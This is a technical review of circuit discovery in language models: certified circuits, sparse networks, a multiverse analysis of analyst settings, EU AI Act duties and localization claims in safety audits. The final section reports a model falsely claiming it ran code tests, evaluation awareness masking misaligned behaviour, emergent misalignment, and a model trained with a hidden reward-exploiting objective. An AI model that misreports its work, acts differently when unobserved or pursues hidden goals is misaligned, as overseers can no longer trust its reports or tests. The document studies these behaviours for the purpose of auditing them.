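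Normalization, the division by activation size that also causes some self-repair, can let a few parts stand in for many. Suppose 100 parts each add 0.1 toward the right answer, and the activations have size 20. After division, the signal is 10/20, or 0.5. A circuit with only five of these parts adds 0.5, but if the activations shrink to size 1, the signal after division is still 0.5. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the divisor improved the circuits' answers on same-gender sentences in a larger model but made them worse in a smaller one, so normalization can't be the whole problem.

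Drori's circuits may be unusually unfaithful because the search replaced removed parts with zeros. Replacing them with average values usually gave larger circuits, with about 100 parts for pronoun matching, and Drori suspects that these would have been more faithful. The results count against the search method but don't show that sparse networks are themselves misleading.

### Voting across subsamples

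*Certified Circuits* replaces the preference for small circuits with a preference for agreement. The method can use any discovery algorithm. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the algorithm on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times with fresh deletions. Each run is a vote on every component, and there are three outcomes:

- **In:** the component appears in more than a share $\tau$ of runs.
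- **Out:** the component is absent from more than a share $\tau$ of runs.
- **Abstain:** neither share is high enough, so the component stays out of the circuit without a certificate.

Because these shares are estimates from 1,000 runs, the method certifies a component only if a statistical test supports the decision. It corrects for the number of components, so the chance that one or more certificates are wrong is at most 0.1%.

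The certificate covers up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and a deletion probability of 0.9, the fraction is 5.67, which rounds down to 5. Each run uses about a tenth of the data.

The formula follows from how many runs the edits can affect. An edited example makes no difference to a run that deletes it. The chance that a run deletes all five edited examples is $0.9^5$, or 59%, so the edits can change at most 41% of runs. A component that appeared in over 95% of runs must still appear in over 54%, which is a majority. Six edits could change 47% of runs and leave the component in only 48% of them all.

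The proof shows only that a component certified as "in" keeps this majority for inclusion on any dataset within the radius. The theorem is stated more strongly, as a guarantee that the component gets the same result. But if its share fell from 95% to 54%, repeating the procedure would produce an abstention and remove it from the circuit. A component at 94% could also rise above the threshold and join, so the certified circuit can change within the radius.

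A higher deletion probability gives a larger radius but leaves less data for each run. For image classifiers, the team used 50 images per class and a deletion probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20 images per run and gives a radius of 1. For GPT-2 small, the team generated 100 prompts per task and used deletion probabilities of up to 0.99, which gave radii of up to 59. At 0.99, a run uses one prompt on average, and about 37% of random draws contain no prompts.

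The table compares certified circuits with circuits from the same algorithm without voting. Size is the share of components kept when accuracy peaks.

| Model and test data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, uncertified | Accuracy, certified | Size, uncertified | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
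| ResNet-101, objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-2, harder indirect-object prompts with new distractions | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |

The vision scores are not evidence of faithfulness. A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes, but on photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the model only 7%. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that labeled every image a crocodile would score 100%. The GPT-2 results are more useful. On the standard prompts for these two tasks, certified circuits matched the model's accuracy with 58% to 75% fewer connections, although the team tried nine combinations of settings and reported the best one for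 each task.

The team says accuracy is higher because voting removes spurious cues. For example, the certified circuit for African crocodiles keeps neurons that respond to teeth and drops ones that respond to birds. This helps if the goal is a good crocodile detector. But if the model partly relies on birds to recognize crocodiles, a circuit without those neurons leaves out something an auditor would want to know.

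### Why a stable circuit can be wrong

A certificate describes how the discovery algorithm responds to changes in the data. It doesn't establish that the algorithm's answer is unique or correct. In the two-head model where either A or B is enough, the result depends entirely on the algorithm:

| How the algorithm chooses | Votes for A and B | Certified result |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one working head, alphabetically | 100% and 0% | A in, B out |
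| Ablates heads one at a time | 0% and 0% | both out |
| Picks one working head at random | about 50% each | abstains on both |

The certificates in the first two rows are valid, since no edit to the dataset would change the votes. But the first gives no sign that a perfectly good alternative exists, and the second excludes both heads that produce the behavior. Similarly, if EAP-IG's formula causes it to misrank two branches, it will misrank them in nearly every subsample. Hadad and colleagues instead certify whether a chosen circuit matches the network over a range of inputs.

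The deletion probability can also change what kind of circuit the vote produces. Suppose the model handles half the prompts through one route and half through another. If deletion leaves one prompt per run, the components of each route appear in about half of the runs, and the method abstains on all components except those the routes share. If it leaves 50 prompts per run, nearly every run contains a mixture, and the method may certify both routes. An analyst could therefore get either the intersection or the union of the two routes from the same model and data.

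### A prior learned from other circuits

Researchers can also try to learn what circuits look like from examples instead of choosing a preference by hand. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) trained a graph neural network on models with planted circuits. For each connection, the network receives the activations on a normal and a contrasting prompt, along with the gradients. It then passes information between neighboring connections and estimates the chance that each one belongs to the circuit.

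Sharing information between neighbors makes sense because connections that feed into the same component can interact. Tan and colleagues prove that, for small changes, the interaction depends on both changes and on the curvature of the downstream response, so no score calculated from one connection alone can capture it.

Tan and colleagues used models from InterpBench and eight new ones made in the same way. On 16 models kept out of training, the median AUROC was 0.946, or 0.926 when connections could not share information. But another method they adapted, which learns from scratch for each model, reached 0.950. Learning from other circuits is feasible, but it hasn't yet shown an advantage in accuracy.

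The bigger problem is that the examples are planted circuits, which Tan and colleagues had to use because they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for ordinary transformers. A method that learns from planted circuits may become biased toward networks without backups like those in GPT-2 small.

### Training the network to be sparse

Gao and colleagues tried to make circuits simpler by changing the network itself. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models learned to write Python, and were tested on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

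The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that second signal determines the closing mark.

There is good evidence that the full model uses some of these circuits. In the circuit for closing nested lists, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The team reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The team would have been unlikely to predict this new failure from a circuit that worked only in isolation.

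Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues list unstable training as another main limitation. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a test on another task.

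Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. The rules held up reliably for a minority of the nonzero weights in two sparse models (15% and 9.6%) and a much smaller share in two dense ones (1.5% and 0.4%).

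None of this shows that the circuits are unique. Gao and colleagues did not search for rivals, and their analysis found redundancy. In the nested-list circuit, one attention layer largely repeats a signal written by the layer before it. The team removed the repeat and strengthened the earlier signal to compensate, mostly to simplify the description. Drori's 100 searches come closest to testing uniqueness in weight-sparse models. They produced circuits that behaved very differently on new sentences, but Drori did not measure how many parts those circuits shared. Wu and colleagues found that sparse models still use different circuits for different templates, which is another reason not to expect a single answer.

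Another approach limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the model's probability for "eat". Removing those 11 from the full model still left 20% of the probability, so they aren't the only neurons that support the answer. For 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons kept at least 95%, with a median of 12. Each of these circuits explains one prediction, so they don't show that a whole task has a circuit this small.

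Sparsity reduced capability modestly at this scale. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires MLP blocks about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same prediction loss.

### Making an existing network sparse

Developers are unlikely to retrain their largest models at 100 times the cost, so several groups have tried adding sparsity after training. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit with few inputs and outputs, which researchers can ablate like any other component. In models with up to 27 billion parameters, these units usually gave circuits with fewer connections than transcoders, which are learned sparse replacements for MLP blocks,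 when both replacements predicted text equally well.

This adds another choice that the model's behavior doesn't determine. A matrix has many factorizations, and finding the best sparse one is NP-hard, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate solver. A different solver could produce different units from the same weights, and therefore a different circuit.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes attention patterns sparse without worsening the model's predictions. The resulting circuits were orders of magnitude smaller. The study leaves open whether sparsity from the start of training would have led to different circuits.

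Sparser weights don't always lead to smaller circuits. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, retrained it to recover accuracy, and found a circuit for each of 100 classes. In the original model, the average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes. In four models pruned with the main method, circuits were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. These circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

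Zhang limited the normalization effect that Drori found and compared circuits that reproduced their own models equally well. Without this limit, the circuits of the original and 70%-pruned models lost more fidelity than those of the 90%-pruned models, which made pruned circuits look smaller than they were. These controls matter for any claim that a sparse network has simpler circuits.

### When a behavior is spread over many components

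Suppose 1,000 components each lower the task loss by 0.0005. Together they lower it by 0.5, but with $\lambda = 0.001$ the size penalty for keeping them is 1, so a learned mask does better by dropping them all. If the analyst also requires a low loss, the search must reach it another way, such as by letting normalization amplify a few components. The resulting circuit looks compact and accurate, with no sign that the behavior was spread across many components.

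A prior learned from planted circuits would also be unreliable here, because its training examples include no behavior to which most of the network contributes a little.

Sparse training changes the network, so a behavior that is spread over 1,000 components in a dense model might need only a dozen in a sparse one. The small circuit, though correct for the sparse model, would then be wrong for the dense model that people use. Learned replacements for parts of a model carry a similar risk. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that a transcoder spanning several layers can turn a computation with many steps into a sum of one-step computations, which reproduces the behavior but omits the intermediate steps.

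Voting can at least warn an analyst that something is wrong. If the discovery algorithm keeps 100 of the 1,000 equal components and noise decides which ones, each is absent from about 90% of runs. With $\tau = 0.95$, that rate is too low for a certificate, so the method abstains on all 1,000, which would alert the analyst. With $\tau = 0.85$, which *Certified Circuits* uses for some GPT-2 tasks, the rate is high enough, and the method would certify that every component that produces the behavior is outside the circuit.

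## What changes when analysts choose different settings

After settling on a prior, an analyst still has to decide what to ablate, what to replace it with and how to score the result, and most of these decisions have several defensible answers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87% for faithfulness.

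Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which is the test that best matches the original hypothesis. Even so, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output usually favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. When they ablated whole heads, filling in values from other prompts gave lower scores than filling in averages.

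Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before comparing the circuit with the model. For example, if the circuit scores 3 on one prompt and 2 on another, while the model scores 4 and 1, both average 2.5, so this method gives 100%. Calculating the circuit's score as a percentage of the model's for each prompt (75% and 200%) and then averaging gives 137.5%.

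A small compiled transformer shows why even careful analysts can't settle on one correct score. At each position in a string, it outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries information that the program needs, but this information is only about position, so it is the same for every input. Like the part that always outputs 1 in the discussion of planted circuits, this connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not when its replacement value comes from another input. Earlier researchers had counted it as part of the true circuit and then faulted three discovery methods for missing it, although those methods used replacement values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

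They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until the analyst also picks an ablation. In the indirect object task, a circuit found with zero ablation must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Under mean ablation that part is assumed, so the circuit only needs to include whatever makes the model pick the right name.

Newer work shows the same sensitivity in some cases but not all. *Circuit Condensation* used values from contrasting prompts to replace those of ablated components when it found circuits for completing Python documentation. With average values as the replacements, the circuits for Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored zero, while one for Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. Chen and colleagues got substantially different circuits by changing only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer. Li and Subramani's conclusions about consistency and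 specificity, however, held when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

### One behavior, 15,840 analyses

These studies mostly vary one or two settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven at once to see how often the description of the model would change. This is a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run the same analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. The method comes from psychology, and *IPMAN* (2026) traces it to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues.

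Mahale again studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The seven choices were the objective for scoring connections, the ablation method, the source of the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed, which here selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

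The full grid had 18,480 combinations. One of the seven objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which Miller and colleagues had released. Mahale left the error in place, since the library was part of what the study was testing, and ran the remaining 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them (52.3%), no circuit met the size threshold. The other 7,561 each gave a circuit.

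A fixed piece of code, the claim map, then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might put in its technical documentation. The main version of the statement has two parts: whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed in size. Mahale avoided using a language model to write the statements because its own variability would have mixed with the variability of the circuits. All nine possible statements occurred:

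| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The most common statement is that the behavior is in early layers, and the second most common is that it is in late layers. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of the same behavior in the same model.

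The two statements mostly describe circuits of very different sizes, which makes the contradiction between them less serious. The published counts imply that about 87% of the circuits behind the leading statement have 5,000 or 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. A random draw of 1,000 connections touches every head and MLP block, so a circuit of 5,000 hardly localizes anything. But even among the 2,492 circuits with only ten connections, two chosen at random lead to different statements 45% of the time.

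### The flip rate and the filing criterion

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two different combinations of settings lead to different statements. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and five of them place a behavior in early layers, three in late layers and two in middle layers. They form 45 pairs. Ten pairs agree on early layers, three on late and one on middle, so 31 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. In general,

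$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of combinations and $n_c$ is the number that lead to statement $c$. For the 7,561 circuits, $F$ is 73.2%. With nine possible statements, it could not have been much higher than 88.9%.

Under the filing criterion, a company could file the most common statement at tolerance $\alpha$ only if the share of combinations leading to it is at least $1 - \alpha$. Mahale tested tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. Among the ten analysts, the top share is 50%, so "early layers" fails at all three, as does the most common statement in GPT-2 small, at 41.1%. A simpler statement for people affected by a decision, with only two possible versions, came closest to passing. Its top share was 72.9%, and 39.5% of pairs of combinations still gave different versions.

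The two measures aren't equally strict. If eight analysts chose early layers and two chose late, the statement would pass the loosest filing test, which has a 20% tolerance, but 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts would disagree, a flip rate of 36%. Mahale had set 20% in advance as the flip rate above which the evidence would count as unstable, so this evidence would fail the stability test.

A company could also pass by choosing which settings to list. The criterion requires it to list every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, but the company draws up the list. In Mahale's data, every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement. If a company listed only settings that returned circuits that large, it would report perfect agreement on a location that means very little.

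The 73.2% flip rate is also not the chance that two real analysts would disagree, because the grid weights popular and rare settings equally. Mahale calls the figure a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible methods, but adding those methods would lower the flip rate if they led to the most common statement.

### What the controls remove

If one setting caused most of the disagreement, a standards body could simply fix it. Mahale therefore calculated the flip rate among combinations that share the same option for a given choice:

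| Choice held fixed | Number of options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 6 that ran | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

The choice of metric matters most, but the flip rate is still nearly 60% when analysts use the same metric. Changing the random seed makes almost no difference, so the disagreement doesn't come from which prompts were sampled.

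The table shows the effect of fixing only one choice at a time, so it can miss the effects of choices that interact. According to Mahale, the interaction between the ablation method and the source of corrupted prompts accounts for 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size. Fixing both might therefore reduce the flip rate much more than fixing either one.

Circuit size mattered more than any single choice. Dropping size from the statement, so that it names only the layers, lowers the flip rate to 57.3%. Comparing only circuits of the same size lowers it to about 27%, whether or not the statement mentions size. That is still above the 20% threshold, and it understates the disagreement among small circuits because it includes the 2,692 very large ones that all lead to the same statement. Without them, the flip rate is about 45%.

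When Mahale compared circuits only with others of the same size, discovered circuits were more stable than random sets of connections, with flip rates of 27.5% and 42.3%. Pooling all sizes reverses the order, with 73.2% for discovered circuits and 67.7% for random ones. The pooled comparison is misleading because random sets of 1,000 connections or more touch every component and so always produce the same statement. The searches therefore do find something about the model, even though different settings lead to different descriptions of it.

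Differences in size may also exaggerate how much the circuits differ. The median pair has a Jaccard index of 0.04, which Mahale describes as almost disjoint. But the published counts imply that in about 47% of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, so the index can't exceed 0.04 even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

The flip rate is harder to interpret because some metrics failed to give a circuit much more often than others. Almost every combination that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, gave one. But 78% of combinations gave none when the metric was sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the circuits found instead of the planned 25%. The choice of metric is also the most influential of the seven choices, so a more balanced set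 might have had a noticeably different flip rate.

Mahale also designed the claim map. Moving the boundaries between the size classes changes the flip rate only slightly, to between 70% and 77%. But every version of the map describes a circuit by features like its location and size, not by its algorithm. Two analysts could agree that the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one, and still report different statements because one kept more of the early heads.

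The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia 160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. Li and Subramani found some related evidence in larger models, where EAP-IG drew more of its components from early layers than relevance patching did. However, both methods favored later layers overall, so the difference was smaller than a flip from early to late.

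### Two studies that seem to disagree

Mahale's results appear to conflict with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where different circuits for copying in Pythia did the same job. If circuits are interchangeable, we might learn little about the model from a changing description of their layers. Mahale tested whether they are interchangeable by checking whether two circuits are right on the same prompts. On average, they were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Two circuits that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

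Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because circuits of some sizes were only about 51% accurate. If being right means preferring the correct name to the wrong one, that is close to guessing, and circuits that can't do the task reveal little about how the model does it. Other circuits were about 95% accurate, and they made so few errors that small details could determine which prompts they got wrong, even if they share a mechanism.

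The Pythia study kept the discovery method fixed and changed the input words, while Mahale kept the task fixed and changed the method. As the letter-counting transformer shows, changing the ablation can change what the circuit has to explain. Two of Mahale's circuits could therefore differ because one has to include the components that produce a name, while the other was found with an ablation that leaves name production intact. The two circuits could both be correct, since they would explain different things.

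The Pythia study's check with EAP-IG is inconclusive because, in the three larger models, EAP-IG's circuits were much less accurate than ACDC's circuits of the same size. EAP-IG may have missed important connections.

A better experiment would collect circuits found under many settings for one model and task, and keep only those that perform the task well under their own settings. It would match the circuits for size and then test each one under every other setting. If the circuits capture one mechanism and the settings define the same problem, a circuit found using averages should do about as well, when tested with values from other prompts, as circuits found using those values. If each circuit works only under its own settings, the analyst can investigate why by restoring the constant signals that the harsher ablation removed, such as the position information in the letter-counting transformer.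 If the circuit then recovers, the settings differed in how much of the same computation the circuit had to include. If it still fails, the circuits probably rely on different mechanisms, or the search missed necessary parts.

The experiment would also need a control with a known answer, such as the Pythia study's small transformers with two separate rules. Until someone runs it, Mahale's 73.2% is best read as a measure of how much the description depends on the settings, not as a count of mechanisms in the model.

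### What EU law requires

Mahale presents the flip rate as a problem for the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. Mahale says the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation describing "how the system reaches its decisions", but the Act's wording is less demanding.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents. Point 2(b) requires the system's design specifications, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimize. Mahale quotes point 2(e) as requiring an assessment of the technical measures that help people interpret outputs. The full passage is about human oversight, and the people are deployers, the organizations that use the system. Other points cover the software architecture, the training data, the testing procedures and the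 measured accuracy.

The annex does not mention circuits or require a provider to identify the internal parts behind an output. A strict regulator might read "general logic" as requiring more than a description of the design. But a provider could probably satisfy the wording with an account of the architecture, the training objective and the test results.

Article 86 has less to do with circuit discovery. It gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". BEUC (2026), a European consumer organization, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Someone refused a loan would learn more from hearing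 that a missed payment counted against them than that the relevant circuit lies in late layers.

The documentation duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. It didn't change Article 86's starting date of August 2, 2026.

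It is less clear how much Article 86 can do before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect will also be largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

The law could later require more, since the Commission may amend Annex IV in light of technical progress, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. For now, Mahale's results matter mainly for a provider that chooses to offer a circuit as evidence. The documentation has to demonstrate that the system complies with the Act, and a description that depends on the analyst's settings would be weak evidence of compliance.

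## Localization claims in published safety audits

AI developers publish some evidence about what happens inside their models, mostly in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. An auditor could use this evidence to show that a component contributes to a behavior, to choose what to edit or monitor, or to argue that a dangerous mechanism is absent. A component can contribute to a behavior even if many others do the same job, but a claim of absence fails if the search misses even one route to the behavior. The audits examined here mostly support claims of contribution, and their conclusions about overall safety are based largely on how the model behaves.

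### Reading activations in plain English

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a natural language autoencoder, a tool that produces an English description of the model's activation at one token. Anthropic gave this tool to an investigator built on Claude, which looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written or went beyond its visible behavior. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. Anthropic lists ten patterns, including leaving out an important caveat and treating an action as approved when the user had not approved it, and concludes that none of them indicates a significant misalignment concern.

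In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no tool for running code. The transcript alone proves that the claim was false. The readout's descriptions at the tokens of that claim included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which is evidence that the activations carried information about the missing test while the model was writing the claim.

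That finding shows what the activations contain but doesn't identify which components produced the false sentence. In this part of the card, Anthropic reports no ablation or steering experiments to test whether the model would have stopped making the claim without that information. It also reports no search for alternative locations and no check that a second autoencoder would give similar descriptions.

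Another example would have been harder to find from behavior. In a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model, the model behaved well and nobody mentioned graders or tests, but the tool described the conversation as a scored exercise at several positions. Agreement between positions is some evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because positions in the same conversation share much of their context. Anthropic does not report how often the tool produces the same description for real conversations, which would help in weighing this evidence.

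The choice of transcripts limits these findings more than the tool does. Anthropic applied the internal analysis to transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged, so the results can't show how common such states are in unflagged transcripts. This gap matters because Anthropic presents the analysis as a safeguard against a model that hides its intentions from behavioral tests. The activations also came from an early snapshot of the model, and further training can change a circuit.

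### Evidence that a component contributes

Other audits have included interventions. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It also inhibited representations of evaluation awareness, which are internal signs that the model is considering whether it is being tested. According to the system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had little effect on other evaluations.

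This is evidence that the inhibited representations contribute to the model's behavior in those tests, even if another set of directions had the same effect. Its meaning for safety is less clear, and Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, so the ordinary evaluations would be too optimistic. Or suspicion may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, and would also help during real use. Mowshowitz thought it should be fairly easy to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same representations are active when real users attempt misuse.

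Mowshowitz also reports that steering made the model mention evaluations less often but sometimes had little effect on awareness that it didn't put into words. The intervention therefore did not remove every representation of being tested. This is consistent with the claim that the inhibited directions contribute, but it would seriously weaken an argument that the model had been tested without any evaluation awareness.

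*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, summarizes another steering experiment, which used directions associated with positive and negative emotion. Pushing activations in the positive direction increased destructive actions, and pushing them in the negative direction reduced such actions. An analyst who had only the labels might easily have guessed the reverse, so the labels could not replace the intervention.

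OpenAI's research paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. The researchers compared sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features that affected the behavior. One, associated with toxic characters, had the strongest effect. We would expect to find several such features if the behavior has more than one point of control. The results support the claim that the strongest feature matters, but not that it is the sole location of misalignment.

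### What circuit tracing established

The most detailed localization claims from a major developer are in two Anthropic papers from 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. They then drew an attribution graph of those features for each prompt they studied. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features.

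One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the model's answer to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the intermediate step matters. The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, which operates together with the first. A report that gave only the two-step route would have been incomplete even for this one prompt.

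The two papers acknowledge several limits. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the graphs include error terms for computation the features don't capture. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to one word instead of another. Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their cases as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in a particular context, without a guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

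These gaps don't invalidate an existence proof. If changing the Texas features changes the answer in the expected way, that result holds even if some attention patterns are unexplained. The gaps and the risk that a cross-layer transcoder leaves out intermediate steps would matter much more if an auditor used the graph to argue that no other mechanism was at work.

### Finding a planted objective

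A 2025 exercise at Anthropic came closer to a real audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models are supposed to score highly.

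Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using several techniques that included sparse autoencoder features, behavioral attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

The three teams that succeeded had access to both the model's weights and its training data, which included documents about reward-model biases, a very strong clue. Only one team worked with restricted access, so its failure is weak evidence against behavioral testing. The exercise shows that an audit with wide access can uncover a planted objective, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from looking inside the network.

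The teams had to state the objective, and they could succeed without naming the components that implement it. If any of ten features would have led an investigator to the same documents, finding one would have been enough, and it wouldn't matter if a second autoencoder returned a different ten. The organizers could also check the answers independently because they knew what they had planted.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* later examined a model with the same kind of hidden objective and went further toward localization. Lindsey and colleagues found that the mechanisms for pursuing the objective were tied to the model's representation of its role as an assistant. But they knew about the objective before they started, so the study tested whether the method can describe a known problem. An auditor of a new model also has to discover the problem.

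### Choosing what to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a network shows an engineer where to change it. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. The method adds noise to the words naming a subject, such as "the Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gives the answer. It then restores the original activations at one place at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Earlier researchers had used causal tracing to argue that middle-layer MLP blocks store facts, and had based an editing method on that conclusion.

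Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and tested whether the tracing results predicted which edits would succeed. When the edit replaced one fact with another, the choice of layer predicted success well, and the tracing result for the particular fact added almost nothing. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

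For example, suppose a model gives "Paris" a score of 5 and "Rome" a score of 0, and one MLP block supplies 3 of the 5 points for Paris. An edit in another layer that adds 6 points to Rome changes the answer without altering that block. Causal tracing identifies where one can restore the old answer, but an editor needs a place to impose a new one, and there may be many such places.

An auditor who changes a behavior by editing a component also can't conclude that the component originally produced it, unless similar edits elsewhere do worse. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the best possible edit at different sets of locations, including random ones. In its example, edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model to behave as desired.

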